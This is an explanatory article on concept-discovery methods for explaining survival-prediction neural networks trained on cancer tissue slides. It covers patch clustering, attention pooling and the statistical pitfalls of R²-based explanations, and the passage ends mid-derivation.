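# Explaining prognostic deep-learning models after training by discovering concepts: benefits and pitfalls

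## Models that predict a patient's outcome from an image, and explanations made after training

A prognostic model uses current data to predict a future outcome, such as death from a disease or a later diagnosis. In cancer medicine, those data are often slides of tissue. After an operation, a laboratory cuts the tumour into thin sections, stains them with two dyes that highlight the cell nuclei and the tissue around them, and scans the slides at high magnification. Pathologists have long judged prognosis from such sections by grading the tumour and recording how far it has spread. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained deep neural networks on the scanned slides and each patient's later survival, without telling them which features to look for. The network gives each patient a single number, the risk score, and a higher score means a worse expected outcome.

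A prognostic model's score can sort patients with some success even when nobody knows what in the tissue produced it. One remedy is to find recognisable features in the images after training and work out how much of the score they account for. Researchers do this to check their models and to look for signs of disease that pathologists have not yet described. How well it serves either purpose depends a good deal on how the model computes the score.

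### From slide to risk score

A scanned slide can have billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small squares called patches. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used patches about half a millimetre across and kept only those that a separate network had identified as being in or near the tumour.

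A neural network then turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers (often around a thousand) that represents the patch inside the model. Patches that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The individual numbers don't necessarily correspond to anything a person could name.

One patient may have a few hundred patches and another tens of thousands, but the last layer of the model needs an input of fixed size. Pooling supplies it by merging the embeddings h₁ to hₙ into one embedding z for the whole patient. The simplest way is the plain average:

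z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Wulczyn and colleagues gave every patch equal weight when pooling, so if ten patches out of a thousand show signs of a poor prognosis, they make up one per cent of the result.

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

aₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)), where sₖ = w · tanh(V hₖ)

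Here V is a table of numbers and w is a list of numbers, both learned during training. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one for any number of patches. The ten ominous patches can now contribute half of the average if that improves the prediction. The weights aₖ are called attention. "Multiple instance learning" means learning from bags of items when each bag is labeled only as a whole.

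A last layer turns z into the risk score. In the simplest case, it multiplies each number in z by a coefficient and adds up the products, written β · z. This equals the sum of aₖ(β · hₖ) over all patches, so each patch contributes its own score, β · hₖ, times its weight, aₖ. Under plain averaging, the patient's score is the mean of the patch scores. Many models put non-linear layers between pooling and the score, and their scores no longer split exactly into patch contributions.

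### Training on outcomes that are only partly known

When a study ends, many patients are still alive, and others have moved away or died of something else. Statisticians call these patients censored, because researchers know only that the event had not happened by a certain date. Dropping them would discard information, since a patient who was well after nine years did better than one who died after two.

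The usual training objective is the Cox partial likelihood. For each observed death, we divide exp(score) for the patient who died by the sum of exp(score) over all patients under observation just before it, including those whose own deaths were never observed. Training tries to maximize the product of these fractions.

Take three patients. A dies after one year, B dies after three, and C is alive at the last contact after six. With risk scores f(A), f(B) and f(C), the partial likelihood is

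exp f(A) / (exp f(A) + exp f(B) + exp f(C)) × exp f(B) / (exp f(B) + exp f(C))

If the model gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0 and C a score of −1, the two fractions are 0.67 and 0.73, and their product is 0.49. Equal scores for all three give a product of 0.17. Reversing the scores, so that C has the highest predicted risk, gives 0.02. C has no fraction of its own because nobody observed C's death, but C's score appears in both denominators, so training pushes it down. Adding the same amount to all three scores does not change the product, so the scores rank patients relative to one another and cannot be read as probabilities of dying.

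*SAGE* (Lamane, Diab and colleagues, 2026) uses another training objective, in which the model predicts the risk of death in each of four follow-up intervals. Its summary score rises with expected survival, so it runs in the opposite direction to a risk score.

Researchers mostly use the concordance index, or C-index, to measure how well a model ranks patients. It is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model puts in the right order, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. *Data mining for censored time-to-event data* (2014) counts a pair as comparable if both events were observed, or if one patient had the event before the other was censored. All three pairs in the example qualify. If the study had lost contact with B after three years, the pair of B and C would not be comparable, since B might have outlived C. The C-index depends only on the order of the predictions.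 *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) gives an example in which a model gets the order of events wrong, for a C-index of 0, but still estimates their times more accurately than its rival. Some models predict whole survival curves, and *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) points out that where these cross, the ranking depends on how each curve is reduced to a number. C-indices from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

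The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is instead calculated for a fixed time. A five-year AUC is the chance that a random patient who died within five years has a higher score than a random patient who survived that long. Without censoring, and with a yes-or-no outcome, it equals the C-index. With censoring, researchers must decide how to handle patients whose five-year status is unknown. In the colorectal study, about a tenth of patients had died of other causes within five years. Wulczyn and colleagues left them out of the AUC and kept them as censored cases in the C-index.

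Current C-index values are modest. Across seven cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, Lamane and colleagues report an average of 0.625, which means the model ranked about five of every eight pairs of patients correctly. Values ranged from 0.77 for a kidney cancer to 0.53 for bladder cancer, where the model was barely better than random guessing. Some of this shortfall must come from chance in the course of the disease, though nobody knows how much. An explanation of such a model may be accurate even though the model's predictions are mediocre.

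### Why prognosis is harder to explain than diagnosis

Multiple instance learning developed around diagnostic problems. In the standard formulation, which Ilse and colleagues adopt, every patch has its own hidden label, and the slide is positive if at least one patch is. A pathologist looking for cancer in a lymph node could in principle mark the patches that contain it, and researchers could then compare those marks with the patches the model singles out.

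A survival label records a later event in the patient's life, and individual patches of the slide have no such label. Survival depends on treatment, general health and luck as well as on what the tissue shows. Wulczyn and colleagues name differences in treatment as a confounder that they could not easily control for. Two patients with near-identical slides may have quite different outcomes, so even a perfect reading of the tissue would leave errors in the predictions.

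The location of the relevant tissue on the slide is also unknown. The colorectal model trained on random draws of 16 patches per patient because a larger draw is less likely to miss all the informative tissue. If one patch in ten were informative, about 19 per cent of draws would still contain no informative patches (0.9 to the power of 16). The true proportion is unknown and probably differs between patients.

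Perhaps the greatest difficulty is that the model may respond to a feature that pathologists have not named. Textbooks list both diagnostic criteria and known prognostic features, but the prognostic features leave much of the difference between patients unexplained. This gap is the reason for training a network, but it also means that there is no complete list against which to check the network's explanation. An unexpected feature in the explanation of a diagnostic model naturally raises the suspicion of an error, whereas with a prognostic model it could be an error or a discovery.

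### Explaining a finished model, or building one on concepts

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) explain why a network's weights generally can't be read to learn how it reaches its predictions. In a classical regression, each coefficient represents something in the world, such as the effect of age. A network spreads what it has learned over many weights, and the effect of any one weight depends on all the others.

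A post-hoc explanation uses a separate procedure to describe the behaviour of a model that has already been trained. The alternative is to build the model on concepts from the start, where a concept is a feature that a person can recognise and name, such as necrosis (dead tissue). A concept-bottleneck model first estimates how much of each concept is present, then computes its prediction from those estimates alone. People can therefore inspect its reasoning, provided the estimates measure what their names suggest. However, someone has to choose the concepts beforehand and usually label examples of them. A pattern missing from the list can affect the prediction only by distorting the estimate of a listed concept, which is a serious drawback when the aim is discovery. A post-hoc method does not restrict the model in this way or reduce its accuracy, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

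Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one patient, for example which part of the slide raised the score. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across a group, for example that patients with more necrosis tend to get higher scores. According to a review by Innani, You and colleagues (2026), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, most methods in the field are post hoc and local. Concept discovery is also typically post hoc, but it is global. A pattern that holds across the group may not explain why a particular patient scored high.

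### What a heatmap leaves out

The most familiar local explanation is the heatmap, which colours each part of the slide by its importance. Attention-based models need almost no extra computation to produce one, since they already calculate the attention weights aₖ. These weights are part of the model's own computation, so they seem to be reliable evidence of how it made its prediction.

A patch contributes aₖ(β · hₖ) to the risk score, but the heatmap displays only aₖ, so it doesn't show whether the patch raises or lowers the score. If two patches each have a weight of 0.3, with patch scores of +2 and −2, one raises the patient's risk score by 0.6 and the other lowers it by 0.6, but both get the same colour. *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) found a U-shaped relation in a model trained to detect metastases in lymph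 nodes, with high attention on both strongly positive and strongly negative areas.

Attention weights can also mislead about location. When Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, kept only the patches with the highest attention, macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the classes, fell by an average of 0.078 across nine datasets and nine model designs. Removing those patches and keeping the rest changed it by only 0.033. The highlighted tissue was therefore not quite enough for the prediction, and was also largely unnecessary. Part of the reason is redundancy. On 73 per cent of the breast slides examined more closely, there were at least two sets of patches with no patch in common, each of which preserved the model's prediction by itself. These results are for classification and come from researchers who propose a competing method, but there is no reason to expect less redundancy when the label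 is survival.

Even a heatmap that highlights the right places does not show which property of those places affects the model's score. A highlighted patch may contain tumour cells, fat, scar tissue and a slight blur from the scanner, and the score could depend on any of these or on a combination. Overlap between a highlighted region and a tumour is weak evidence that the model uses the tumour. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that in breast MRI, a map can fall on a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way it was prepared. Finding out what the model responds to requires comparing many patches from many patients and looking for what the high-scoring ones share.

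### Checking the model and finding new biology

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two reasons for explaining a trained model, model audit and scientific inference, and warn against confusing them. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or standards. A scientist who wants to learn from the model has to trust it to some degree, so Freiesleben and colleagues place several rounds of auditing before scientific inference.

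Suppose a model gives higher scores to slides from an old scanner, which the hospital happened to use in years when treatment was worse. This finding is useful to an auditor, because the model will fail at the next hospital, but a biologist learns nothing about cancer from it. The auditor needs evidence of whether the model's score changes when the scanner's signature changes and the tissue stays the same, which survival data can't provide.

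Experts disagree about how much clinics need an audit of this kind. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, assembled by the European Society for Medical Oncology, which rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability as only recommended. The reasoning is that a tool validated in trials may not need a mechanistic explanation for every prediction. Innani and colleagues think that explanations matter more in early adoption and high-stakes decisions.

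Evidence about the biology has to come from outside the model. Oh and Jin (2026) make the general argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Researchers can check that a model's predictions match what happens and that an explanation matches the model. Neither check tests how the disease works, so even perfect results on both would not show that the model's predictions rest on the disease's actual mechanism. A model could predict lung cancer from yellow-stained fingers, and a faithful explanation would correctly name the fingers, though smoking causes both. On this view, explaining a model yields candidate hypotheses, and an explanation qualifies as one only if prior theory, other evidence or the prospect of a test supports it.

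Freiesleben and colleagues are more hopeful, but about a narrower claim. They hold that analysing a well-trained model in the right way can show how features and outcomes are associated in the population, with error bars. They agree that inferring causes requires further assumptions. The narrower claim is still useful for prognosis, since stained fingers would be a usable warning sign even though they don't cause the disease. Researchers can also test the association without the model, by measuring the feature in new patients and recording who dies. A feature could pass that test even if the model doesn't use it to compute its score.

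## Clustering image patches to explain a risk score

Wulczyn and colleagues used a linear regression to test how well information from routine pathology reports, including age, sex, tumour grade, depth of invasion and spread to lymph nodes, could predict their colorectal cancer model's risk scores. These variables accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in scores between patients (R² = 0.18). Patients with deeper tumours and more affected lymph nodes tended to score higher, as expected, but most of the variation came from other features of the images.

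To find that source, they grouped patches that look alike, measured how much of each group every patient had, and reran the regression on these amounts. Their study introduced this way of explaining a prognostic model, first as a preprint in November 2020 and then in a journal in April 2021.

### From patches to ten described clusters

All the slides came from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. The patients had stage II or III disease, meaning the cancer had not reached distant organs. Wulczyn and colleagues trained the prognostic model on 2,439 patients and used another 1,213 to choose its settings. They then tested it on 1,239 other patients from the same years (1984 to 2007) and on 738 later ones (2008 to 2013). The five-year AUC was 0.70 in the first test group and 0.69 in the second. They looked for an explanation only after these tests, and they call this analysis exploratory.

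The embeddings for the clustering came from a network that was separate from the prognostic model and measures how alike two images look. *Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) had already used such a network in a search tool for pathologists. That network was trained on about 500 million everyday images in 18,000 classes, such as dogs, trees and manufactured objects, and on no tissue slides. Each training example had three images, two from one class and one from another, and training adjusted the network until the matching pair had closer embeddings than the mismatched pair. Each of the search tool's embeddings has 128 numbers.

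Wulczyn and colleagues computed embeddings for 100,000 tumour-containing patches from the training patients and grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. This reduces the total squared distance between the patches and their centres:

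‖h₁ − μ(1)‖² + ‖h₂ − μ(2)‖² + … + ‖hₙ − μ(n)‖²

Here hᵢ is the embedding of patch i and μ(i) is the centre nearest to it. The user must choose k. Wulczyn and colleagues tried eight values (10, 25, 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500) and chose 200, which gave the best fit to the risk scores of the 1,213 tuning patients when the regression was limited to ten clusters.

They then kept the 200 centres fixed and assigned every tumour-containing patch from the validation patients to the nearest one. The first validation set had about 2.6 million patches, or some 2,070 per patient. Each clustering-derived feature is the percentage of a patient's patches that fall in one cluster. Every patient therefore ends up with 200 numbers that sum to 100, whatever the size of the tumour. The regression has the form

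risk score ≈ b₀ + b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + b₂₀₀p₂₀₀

where p₁ is the percentage in cluster 1, and so on. Since the percentages sum to 100, a patient with more of one cluster must have less of the others, and a coefficient only compares one kind of tissue with the rest.

A linear regression suits this particular model unusually well, because its plain averaging makes a patient's score the mean of the patch scores. Grouping the patches by cluster gives

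risk score = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + q₂₀₀m₂₀₀

where q₁ is the fraction of the patient's patches in cluster 1 and m₁ is the average score of those patches. (The final score combines five such models, which makes no difference if it is their average.) If the patches in a cluster had the same average score in every patient, the fractions would determine the risk score exactly and R² would be 1. The regression falls short of 1 because patches from different patients can fall in the same cluster and still get different scores.

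To get a list short enough for people to study, Wulczyn and colleagues used forward stepwise selection, which starts with no clusters and repeatedly adds the one that raises R² the most, until there are ten. This takes about 2,000 regressions, whereas trying every possible set of ten would take more than 10¹⁶. But if the amounts of two clusters rise and fall together across patients, the first one added leaves little for the second to explain, so a cluster closely tied to the score can be missing from the final ten.

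Pathologists then described each of the ten clusters after looking at the 15 patches nearest its centre, all from different patients, without knowing anything else about the cluster. They filled in a form on the tumour, supporting tissue, fat and immune cells, and added a description in their own words. The article reports two reviewers in its methods section but three in its results.

### What the clusters accounted for

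The ten clusters reached an adjusted R² of 0.57 in the first validation set and 0.61 in the second, compared with 0.73 and 0.80 for all 200 clusters. The ten therefore explained about three quarters as much of the variance in the risk score as the full set did, and about three times as much as the clinical and pathological variables. The adjustment makes some allowance for the number of inputs, but a regression with 200 inputs and 738 patients still calls for caution.

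Four of the ten clusters were associated with higher risk. The one with the largest positive coefficient shows small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells next to a lot of fat, and Wulczyn and colleagues named it the tumour adipose feature (TAF). Poorly differentiated cells have lost most of their resemblance to the normal tissue they came from. In another cluster, the patches are mostly stroma, the supporting tissue, with fairly little tumour. The other two contain small groups of high-grade tumour cells surrounded by desmoplasia, the scar-like tissue that grows in response to a tumour.

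Five of the six low-risk clusters show low- to intermediate-grade tumour, most of it still forming glands or tubules, and the sixth consists largely of out-of-focus patches. Overall, the model's scores rise as the tumour loses its glandular structure and breaks up into small groups of cells. This agrees with how pathologists grade tumours, although the recorded grade explained little of the score.

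Wulczyn and colleagues fitted the regression separately in each of the two validation sets, so comparing the coefficients gives a rough check on how stable the result is. TAF had coefficients of 0.23 and 0.29, and the most strongly protective cluster, low-grade tumour with tubules, had −0.35 and −0.38. A cluster of intermediate-grade tumour with irregular tubules had −0.23 in the first set but −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, in the second. The clusters with the most positive and most negative coefficients look more dependable than some of those in between.

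They also compared the clusters with signs that pathologists already associate with a poor prognosis. Pathologists marked these signs on 161 slides, and the team averaged the model's scores over the marked patches.

| Tissue in the patch | Average patch score |
|---|---|
| TAF cluster | 2.76 |
| Lymphovascular invasion (tumour cells inside vessels) | 1.03 |
| Cluster with predominant stroma | 0.97 |
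| Perineural invasion (tumour cells along nerves) | 0.75 |
| Two clusters of small groups of high-grade cells | 0.74 each |
| Budding (single cells or tiny groups breaking away) inside the tumour | 0.33 |
| Budding at the tumour's edge | 0.10 |
| Other tumour tissue | −0.46 |
| Polyps | −0.86 |
| Cluster of low-grade tumour with tubules | −0.87 |

The order of the scores is reassuring, since vessel and nerve invasion score well above ordinary tumour, and polyps well below it. The gap between 2.76 and 1.03 is harder to interpret. Patches in a cluster look alike as a whole, whereas a patch half a millimetre across with an invaded vessel in one corner may be mostly ordinary tumour. TAF is also the highest-scoring of 200 clusters, while the team chose the known signs in advance. And the average for lymphovascular invasion is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.33 to 1.95.

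A high patch score does not make a feature important for a patient's score either, because the patient's score also depends on how much of the tissue has that feature. Take a patient whose patches all score −0.46, the average for other tumour tissue. Replacing 5 per cent of them with TAF patches that have the average score of 2.76 would raise the patient's score only to −0.30. Wulczyn and colleagues reported no TAF in half of the stage II patients in the first validation set and 38 per cent in the second, so differences in score among those patients must come from other tissue.

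### The same procedure on an attention model

Le's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Post-hoc Interpretation of Deep Learning-based Survival Model on Colorectal Cancer*, applied a version of this procedure to a more recent kind of model. Amanda Laurila had built the model for an earlier thesis, using slides from 1,381 patients who had surgery at Helsinki University Hospital between 1982 and 2009. UNI2-h, a large network pretrained on tissue images, produces the embeddings, and an attention layer pools them. The model then predicts the probability that the patient will die of colorectal cancer within five years, with an AUC of 0.79.

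Le analysed only images for which the model gave one of the two outcomes a probability of at least 0.8, and only the 50 patches with the highest attention in each. Le grouped the UNI2-h embeddings of these patches into 75 clusters, counted how many patches of each image fell in each cluster, and used forward stepwise selection to find the ten clusters that best reproduced the predicted probability of death (R² = 0.739).

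Ten clusters in the 2021 colorectal study reached only 0.57 to 0.61, but this does not show that the newer explanation is better. Le also urges caution, citing differences in the data, models and embeddings. One reason for caution is that the Turku model computes its prediction from the UNI2-h embeddings, the same embeddings that Le clustered. Wulczyn and colleagues, by contrast, had to reproduce their model's scores using clusters from a network unconnected to the model.

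The restriction to confident predictions probably matters even more. It leaves only images with a predicted probability of death below 0.2 or above 0.8. Suppose a feature indicates only whether the predicted probability is above or below 0.5. If the predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this feature has an R² of 0.75. If half are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1, its R² rises to 0.98. The real predictions won't follow either pattern exactly, but excluding the uncertain ones makes a high R² much easier to reach.

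Like Wulczyn and colleagues, Le reports small groups of poorly differentiated cells and abundant stroma where the model predicts death, and preserved glands where it predicts survival. This agreement is useful support because the patients, the network and the pooling were all different. However, Le found that an immature form of desmoplasia was prominent in the images with a high predicted risk, while Wulczyn and colleagues saw nothing remarkable about desmoplasia across their ten clusters. None of the clusters that Le describes corresponds to TAF, although many of the high-attention patches in the images with predicted deaths lay where the tumour was invading, including in the surrounding fat.

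Patch size may be part of the reason. Le's patches are about 0.06 millimetres across, compared with half a millimetre in the Graz study, so they cover roughly a seventieth of the area. A single fat cell can fill much of one of Le's patches, leaving little room for tumour cells.

### How the analyst's choices shape the result

The embedding network determines which patches count as similar. Hegde and colleagues tested their search tool on prostate tissue by checking whether any of the first five results showed the same structure as the query, such as a nerve or an artery. At least one did for 62 per cent of queries, compared with 44 per cent for an older method without a neural network and 28 per cent for random results. Many of the errors confused similar-looking structures, such as arteries and veins. A network trained on everyday images therefore picks up a good deal of tissue structure,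 but clusters built on it will mix some structures that a pathologist would separate. If the prognostic model depends on a distinction that the clusters blur, that part of its score ends up in the residual. Wulczyn and colleagues accept this and suggest that embeddings from other networks might reveal further features.

Images can also be alike in ways that don't matter, such as the organ or the stain, which Hegde and colleagues give as examples. Using a network trained on tissue does not remove this problem. Even after a correction for staining differences, a few of Le's ten clusters consisted of pale patches or only collagen fibres.

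Another option is to cluster the embeddings of the model under study. *Quantification-based explainable artificial intelligence for deep learning decisions* (Takagi, Takeyama and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that tells liver cancer from non-cancerous liver tissue, keeping only clusters made up almost entirely of patches the model had classified correctly. Such clusters are more likely to follow distinctions the model makes. But patches can be close in a model's embedding because they lead to the same prediction, even if they look different, and a pathologist may then struggle to name what they share.

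Researchers have chosen the number of clusters in different ways. Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021), in *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, chose 25 because it was the smallest number that still gave visually consistent groups. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Histological Grading in Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2025), a study of skin cancer, also used 25 clusters, but based the choice on the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how close each patch is to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. Like the colorectal study, the skin cancer study then describes each slide by its cluster proportions.

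In the colorectal study, k = 200 was best for a regression that could use only ten clusters. When k is small, each cluster mixes tissue with high and low patch scores. Increasing k makes the clusters more uniform, but each covers less of the slide, so ten of them leave out more tissue. The best k would probably have been different with a limit of five or fifty clusters.

In Le's results, the R² of the ten best clusters depended heavily on the total number of clusters, k. It was 0.739 with 75 clusters, 0.636 with 100 and 0.484 with 125, then rose slightly to 0.544 with 135. The silhouette score did not help in choosing k, because it stayed between about 0.03 and 0.04, showing that the clusters overlapped heavily at every setting. Le chose 75, the smallest of the six values compared, because it had the highest R² and because larger values mostly split the same tissue patterns into smaller groups.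 The model was the same each time, so the finding that ten features explain 74 per cent of its output depends partly on k.

*Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype* (2026), a study of brain tumours, warns more broadly that the derived features depend strongly on the clustering algorithm, any prior compression of the embeddings, and the settings of both. One remedy is to repeat the clustering and check which clusters reappear. Wulczyn and colleagues did this for TAF. They computed new cluster centres from the second validation set, used them to select patches in the first, and again found tumour cells next to fat. TAF is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, but they report no such check for the other nine clusters.

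The choice of patches limits what the clusters can contain. The 100,000 patches that Wulczyn and colleagues sampled amount to about 41 per training patient. A pattern found in one patch out of 10,000 would appear about ten times in the sample, probably too few to get its own cluster centre, so its patches would join the nearest cluster. Le's selection leaves out most of the tissue that the model used in its calculation. The resulting clusters describe tissue that the model weights heavily and cannot include tissue whose low weights add up over thousands of patches.

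The names of the clusters depend on which patches the reviewers see. They saw the 15 nearest the centre, which are the most typical, but an average cluster has about 13,000 patches in the first validation set alone, and those further out may fit the description poorly. Patch scores within the TAF cluster also vary a good deal, with the middle half running from 1.66 to 3.74. Gamble and colleagues used a similar selection, showing their five pathologists the ten patches nearest each centre. A random sample from each cluster would look less uniform but represent it better.

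Several of the ten descriptions are also hard to tell apart. Two low-risk clusters are both described as intermediate-grade tumour with irregular tubules and mature desmoplasia, and differ mainly in that one also has small areas of immune cells. Wulczyn and colleagues write that pathologists could reproducibly identify the ten features, but they tested this only for TAF. It remains unclear whether a pathologist could use the other nine written descriptions to sort new patches as the algorithm does.

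Takagi and colleagues find describing clusters by hand laborious, so they use measurements instead. Software outlines the cell nuclei in each patch, and a second model selects the measurements that best characterise each cluster, such as the nuclei's size, the irregularity of their shape or the density of the material inside them. These descriptions are repeatable and cover every patch in the cluster. However, they can only include what the software measures, and measurements of nuclei alone would probably have missed the fat in TAF.

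## What explained variance measures and how to read it

Wulczyn and colleagues use R² to express how well each set of features accounts for the risk scores. It compares the errors of a regression with the errors from giving every patient the average score. Let Sᵢ be the model's risk score for patient i, Ŝᵢ the regression's prediction of that score, and S̄ the average score. Then

R² = 1 − [(S₁ − Ŝ₁)² + … + (Sₙ − Ŝₙ)²] / [(S₁ − S̄)² + … + (Sₙ − S̄)²]

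An R² of 1 means the regression reproduces every score exactly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than predicting the average score for every patient. Suppose a regression predicts five patients' scores from the percentage of each patient's patches that fall in some cluster, which ranges from 0 to 20 per cent.

| Patient | Patches in the cluster | Model's score | Regression's prediction | Residual |
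|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | −1.0 | −0.96 | −0.04 |
| B | 5% | −0.6 | −0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 10% | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| D | 15% | 0.2 | 0.48 | −0.28 |
| E | 20% | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The squared residuals add up to 0.256. The average score is 0, and the squared distances from it add up to 2.56, so R² is 1 − 0.256/2.56 = 0.90.

This calculation does not use survival data. Suppose A dies first, followed by B, D and C, while E is still alive at the end of the study. The model then ranks every pair of patients in the wrong order, so its C-index is 0, but R² is still 0.90. A cluster may also predict survival well but add nothing to R², because the model's score does not vary with it.

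Wulczyn and colleagues rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so the regression's typical error is √(1 − R²). Their R² for ten clusters in the first validation set was 0.57, which gives a typical error of √0.43, or about 0.66 standard deviations. Even an R² of 0.80 would leave a typical error of 0.45 standard deviations.

### How much of the fit is luck

A regression with many inputs fits partly by chance. If p inputs have nothing to do with the scores of n patients, R² still averages p/(n − 1). For 200 clusters and the 738 patients of the second validation set, that is 200/737, or about 0.27. (The percentages add up to 100, so strictly only 199 of the inputs count, but the result is the same to two decimals.) Adjusted R² removes this average gain:

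adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

With the adjustment, pure noise scores 0 on average. The reported 0.80 for all 200 clusters is adjusted, and working backwards from it gives a raw R² of about 0.85.

The adjusted figure estimates how well the best linear equation would do in the whole population from which the patients came. Karch's *Improving on Adjusted R-Squared* compares the usual formula with several alternatives for estimating that quantity. The fitted equation predicts less well in new patients than the best equation would, because each of its 200 coefficients has some error. The documentation of *adjust_Rsq*, a function for the statistical software R, therefore lists separate corrections for the population value and for the fit in new cases.

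A rough correction for new patients multiplies the unexplained part by (n − 1)/(n − p − 1) once more. With 200 clusters and 738 patients, this factor is 1.37, which raises the unexplained part from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowers the expected R² to 0.73. In the table below, the adjusted values come from Wulczyn and colleagues, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

| Inputs and patients | Average R² from pure noise | Raw R² | Adjusted R² | Expected R² in new patients |
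|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clusters, 1,239 patients | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10 clusters, 738 patients | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 200 clusters, 1,239 patients | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 200 clusters, 738 patients | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The choice of column barely affects the results for ten clusters but matters a good deal for 200. In the second validation set, the advantage of the full set over the ten clusters shrinks from 0.19 to about 0.13.

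### Selection and refitting

The adjustment formula counts only the inputs in the final regression, not those the analyst tried and dropped. A regression on the best ten of 200 clusters therefore gets the same small correction as one on ten clusters chosen in advance.

How much this matters depends on which patients Wulczyn and colleagues used for the selection. They chose the number of clusters on the tuning patients, so that choice did not use the validation sets. They report that the stepwise selection of the ten aimed for the highest R², but not which patients they used for it. If they used the tuning patients, both validation results are free of selection bias. If they used one of the validation sets, the result in the other is still free of it, and R² is at least 0.57 in both.

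The possible bias is also small at these sample sizes. Picking the ten best of 200 columns of pure noise would give an adjusted R² of roughly 0.06 with 738 patients and about 0.04 with 1,239. With 100 patients the bias would be several times larger, so the same procedure would be much less trustworthy in a small study.

A separate problem is that Wulczyn and colleagues estimated new coefficients in each validation set. The value of 0.61 therefore shows that some weighting of the ten clusters fits the later patients, but not that the weighting from the earlier patients would. The difference may be slight with only ten coefficients, but the later patients differed in tumour stage and age, and one coefficient fell almost to zero. A stricter test would fit the equation once and apply it unchanged to both sets. Wulczyn and colleagues did this elsewhere in the article when they combined the risk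 score with clinical variables to predict survival, fitting the equation on the tuning patients and calculating the C-index in the validation sets.

### What a linear fit on cluster shares stands for

The colorectal model's design comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Deep learning-based survival prediction for multiple cancer types using histopathology images* (2019). Both models take a plain average of the embeddings and pass it to a single layer, which is a logistic regression in the earlier paper and a Cox regression in the colorectal study. Both layers compute a weighted sum of the averaged embedding, but the logistic layer then converts the sum into a probability.

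The score is therefore q₁m₁ + … + q₂₀₀m₂₀₀, each cluster's share of the patient's patches times their average score. Wulczyn and colleagues do not break this sum down, but it splits into two parts if μ is a cluster's average score over all patients:

score = [q₁μ₁ + … + q₂₀₀μ₂₀₀] + [q₁(m₁ − μ₁) + … + q₂₀₀(m₂₀₀ − μ₂₀₀)]

The left bracket depends only on tissue composition, or how much of each kind of tissue the patient has, so a linear regression on the cluster shares can reproduce it exactly. The right bracket contains the differences within clusters, which arise when patches of the same kind score higher in one patient than in another. Suppose half of a patient's patches fall in a cluster with an average score of 1 and half in a cluster with an average of −1. Composition alone gives this patient a score of 0. If this patient's patches average 1.4 in the first cluster and still average −1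 in the second, the score is 0.2, all of it from the right bracket.

The variation that the 200 clusters leave unexplained, about 20 to 27 per cent, must therefore come from differences inside clusters. Such differences could account for more than this, because the regression credits the cluster shares with any that rise and fall with them. The differences must also affect many of a patient's patches together. If patches in a cluster varied independently, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, the average of some 2,000 of them would have a standard deviation of only 0.02.

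Wulczyn and colleagues take the unexplained fifth of the variance as a sign that their clusters missed some tissue features. A finer property of the whole tumour would produce this kind of shift. So would a difference in staining or section thickness, although they standardised the colours to reduce such effects. Checking whether a patient's patches score unusually high in every cluster, including clusters of quite different tissue, would help to distinguish a slide-wide effect from a change in one kind of tissue.

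When the regression includes all 200 clusters, only the differences between coefficients have meaning, because adding 0.1 to every coefficient and subtracting 10 from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. With only ten clusters in the regression, each coefficient is relative to the other 190 clusters combined.

The ten coefficients must reflect more than the contribution of each cluster's own tissue. They must also reflect other things that vary with these clusters, such as the amounts of other tissue or shifts in score across the whole slide. Otherwise, each coefficient would be proportional to the gap between its cluster's average patch score and the average of the remaining tissue. In the first validation set, TAF has a coefficient of 0.23 and an average patch score of 2.76, while the low-grade cluster with tubules has a coefficient of −0.35 and an average score of −0.87. Both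 could be proportional to the gap only if the remaining tissue averaged about 1.3, but no cluster except TAF averages more than 0.97. A cluster can therefore partly serve as a proxy even when the model is as simple as this one.

### Why attention breaks the sum

With attention, the fraction of patches in a cluster no longer determines how much the cluster counts. Take the most favourable case, in which all patches in a cluster have the same score μ and the same raw weight w before the weights are divided by their total. The patient's score is then

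score = (q₁w₁μ₁ + q₂w₂μ₂ + …) / (q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + …)

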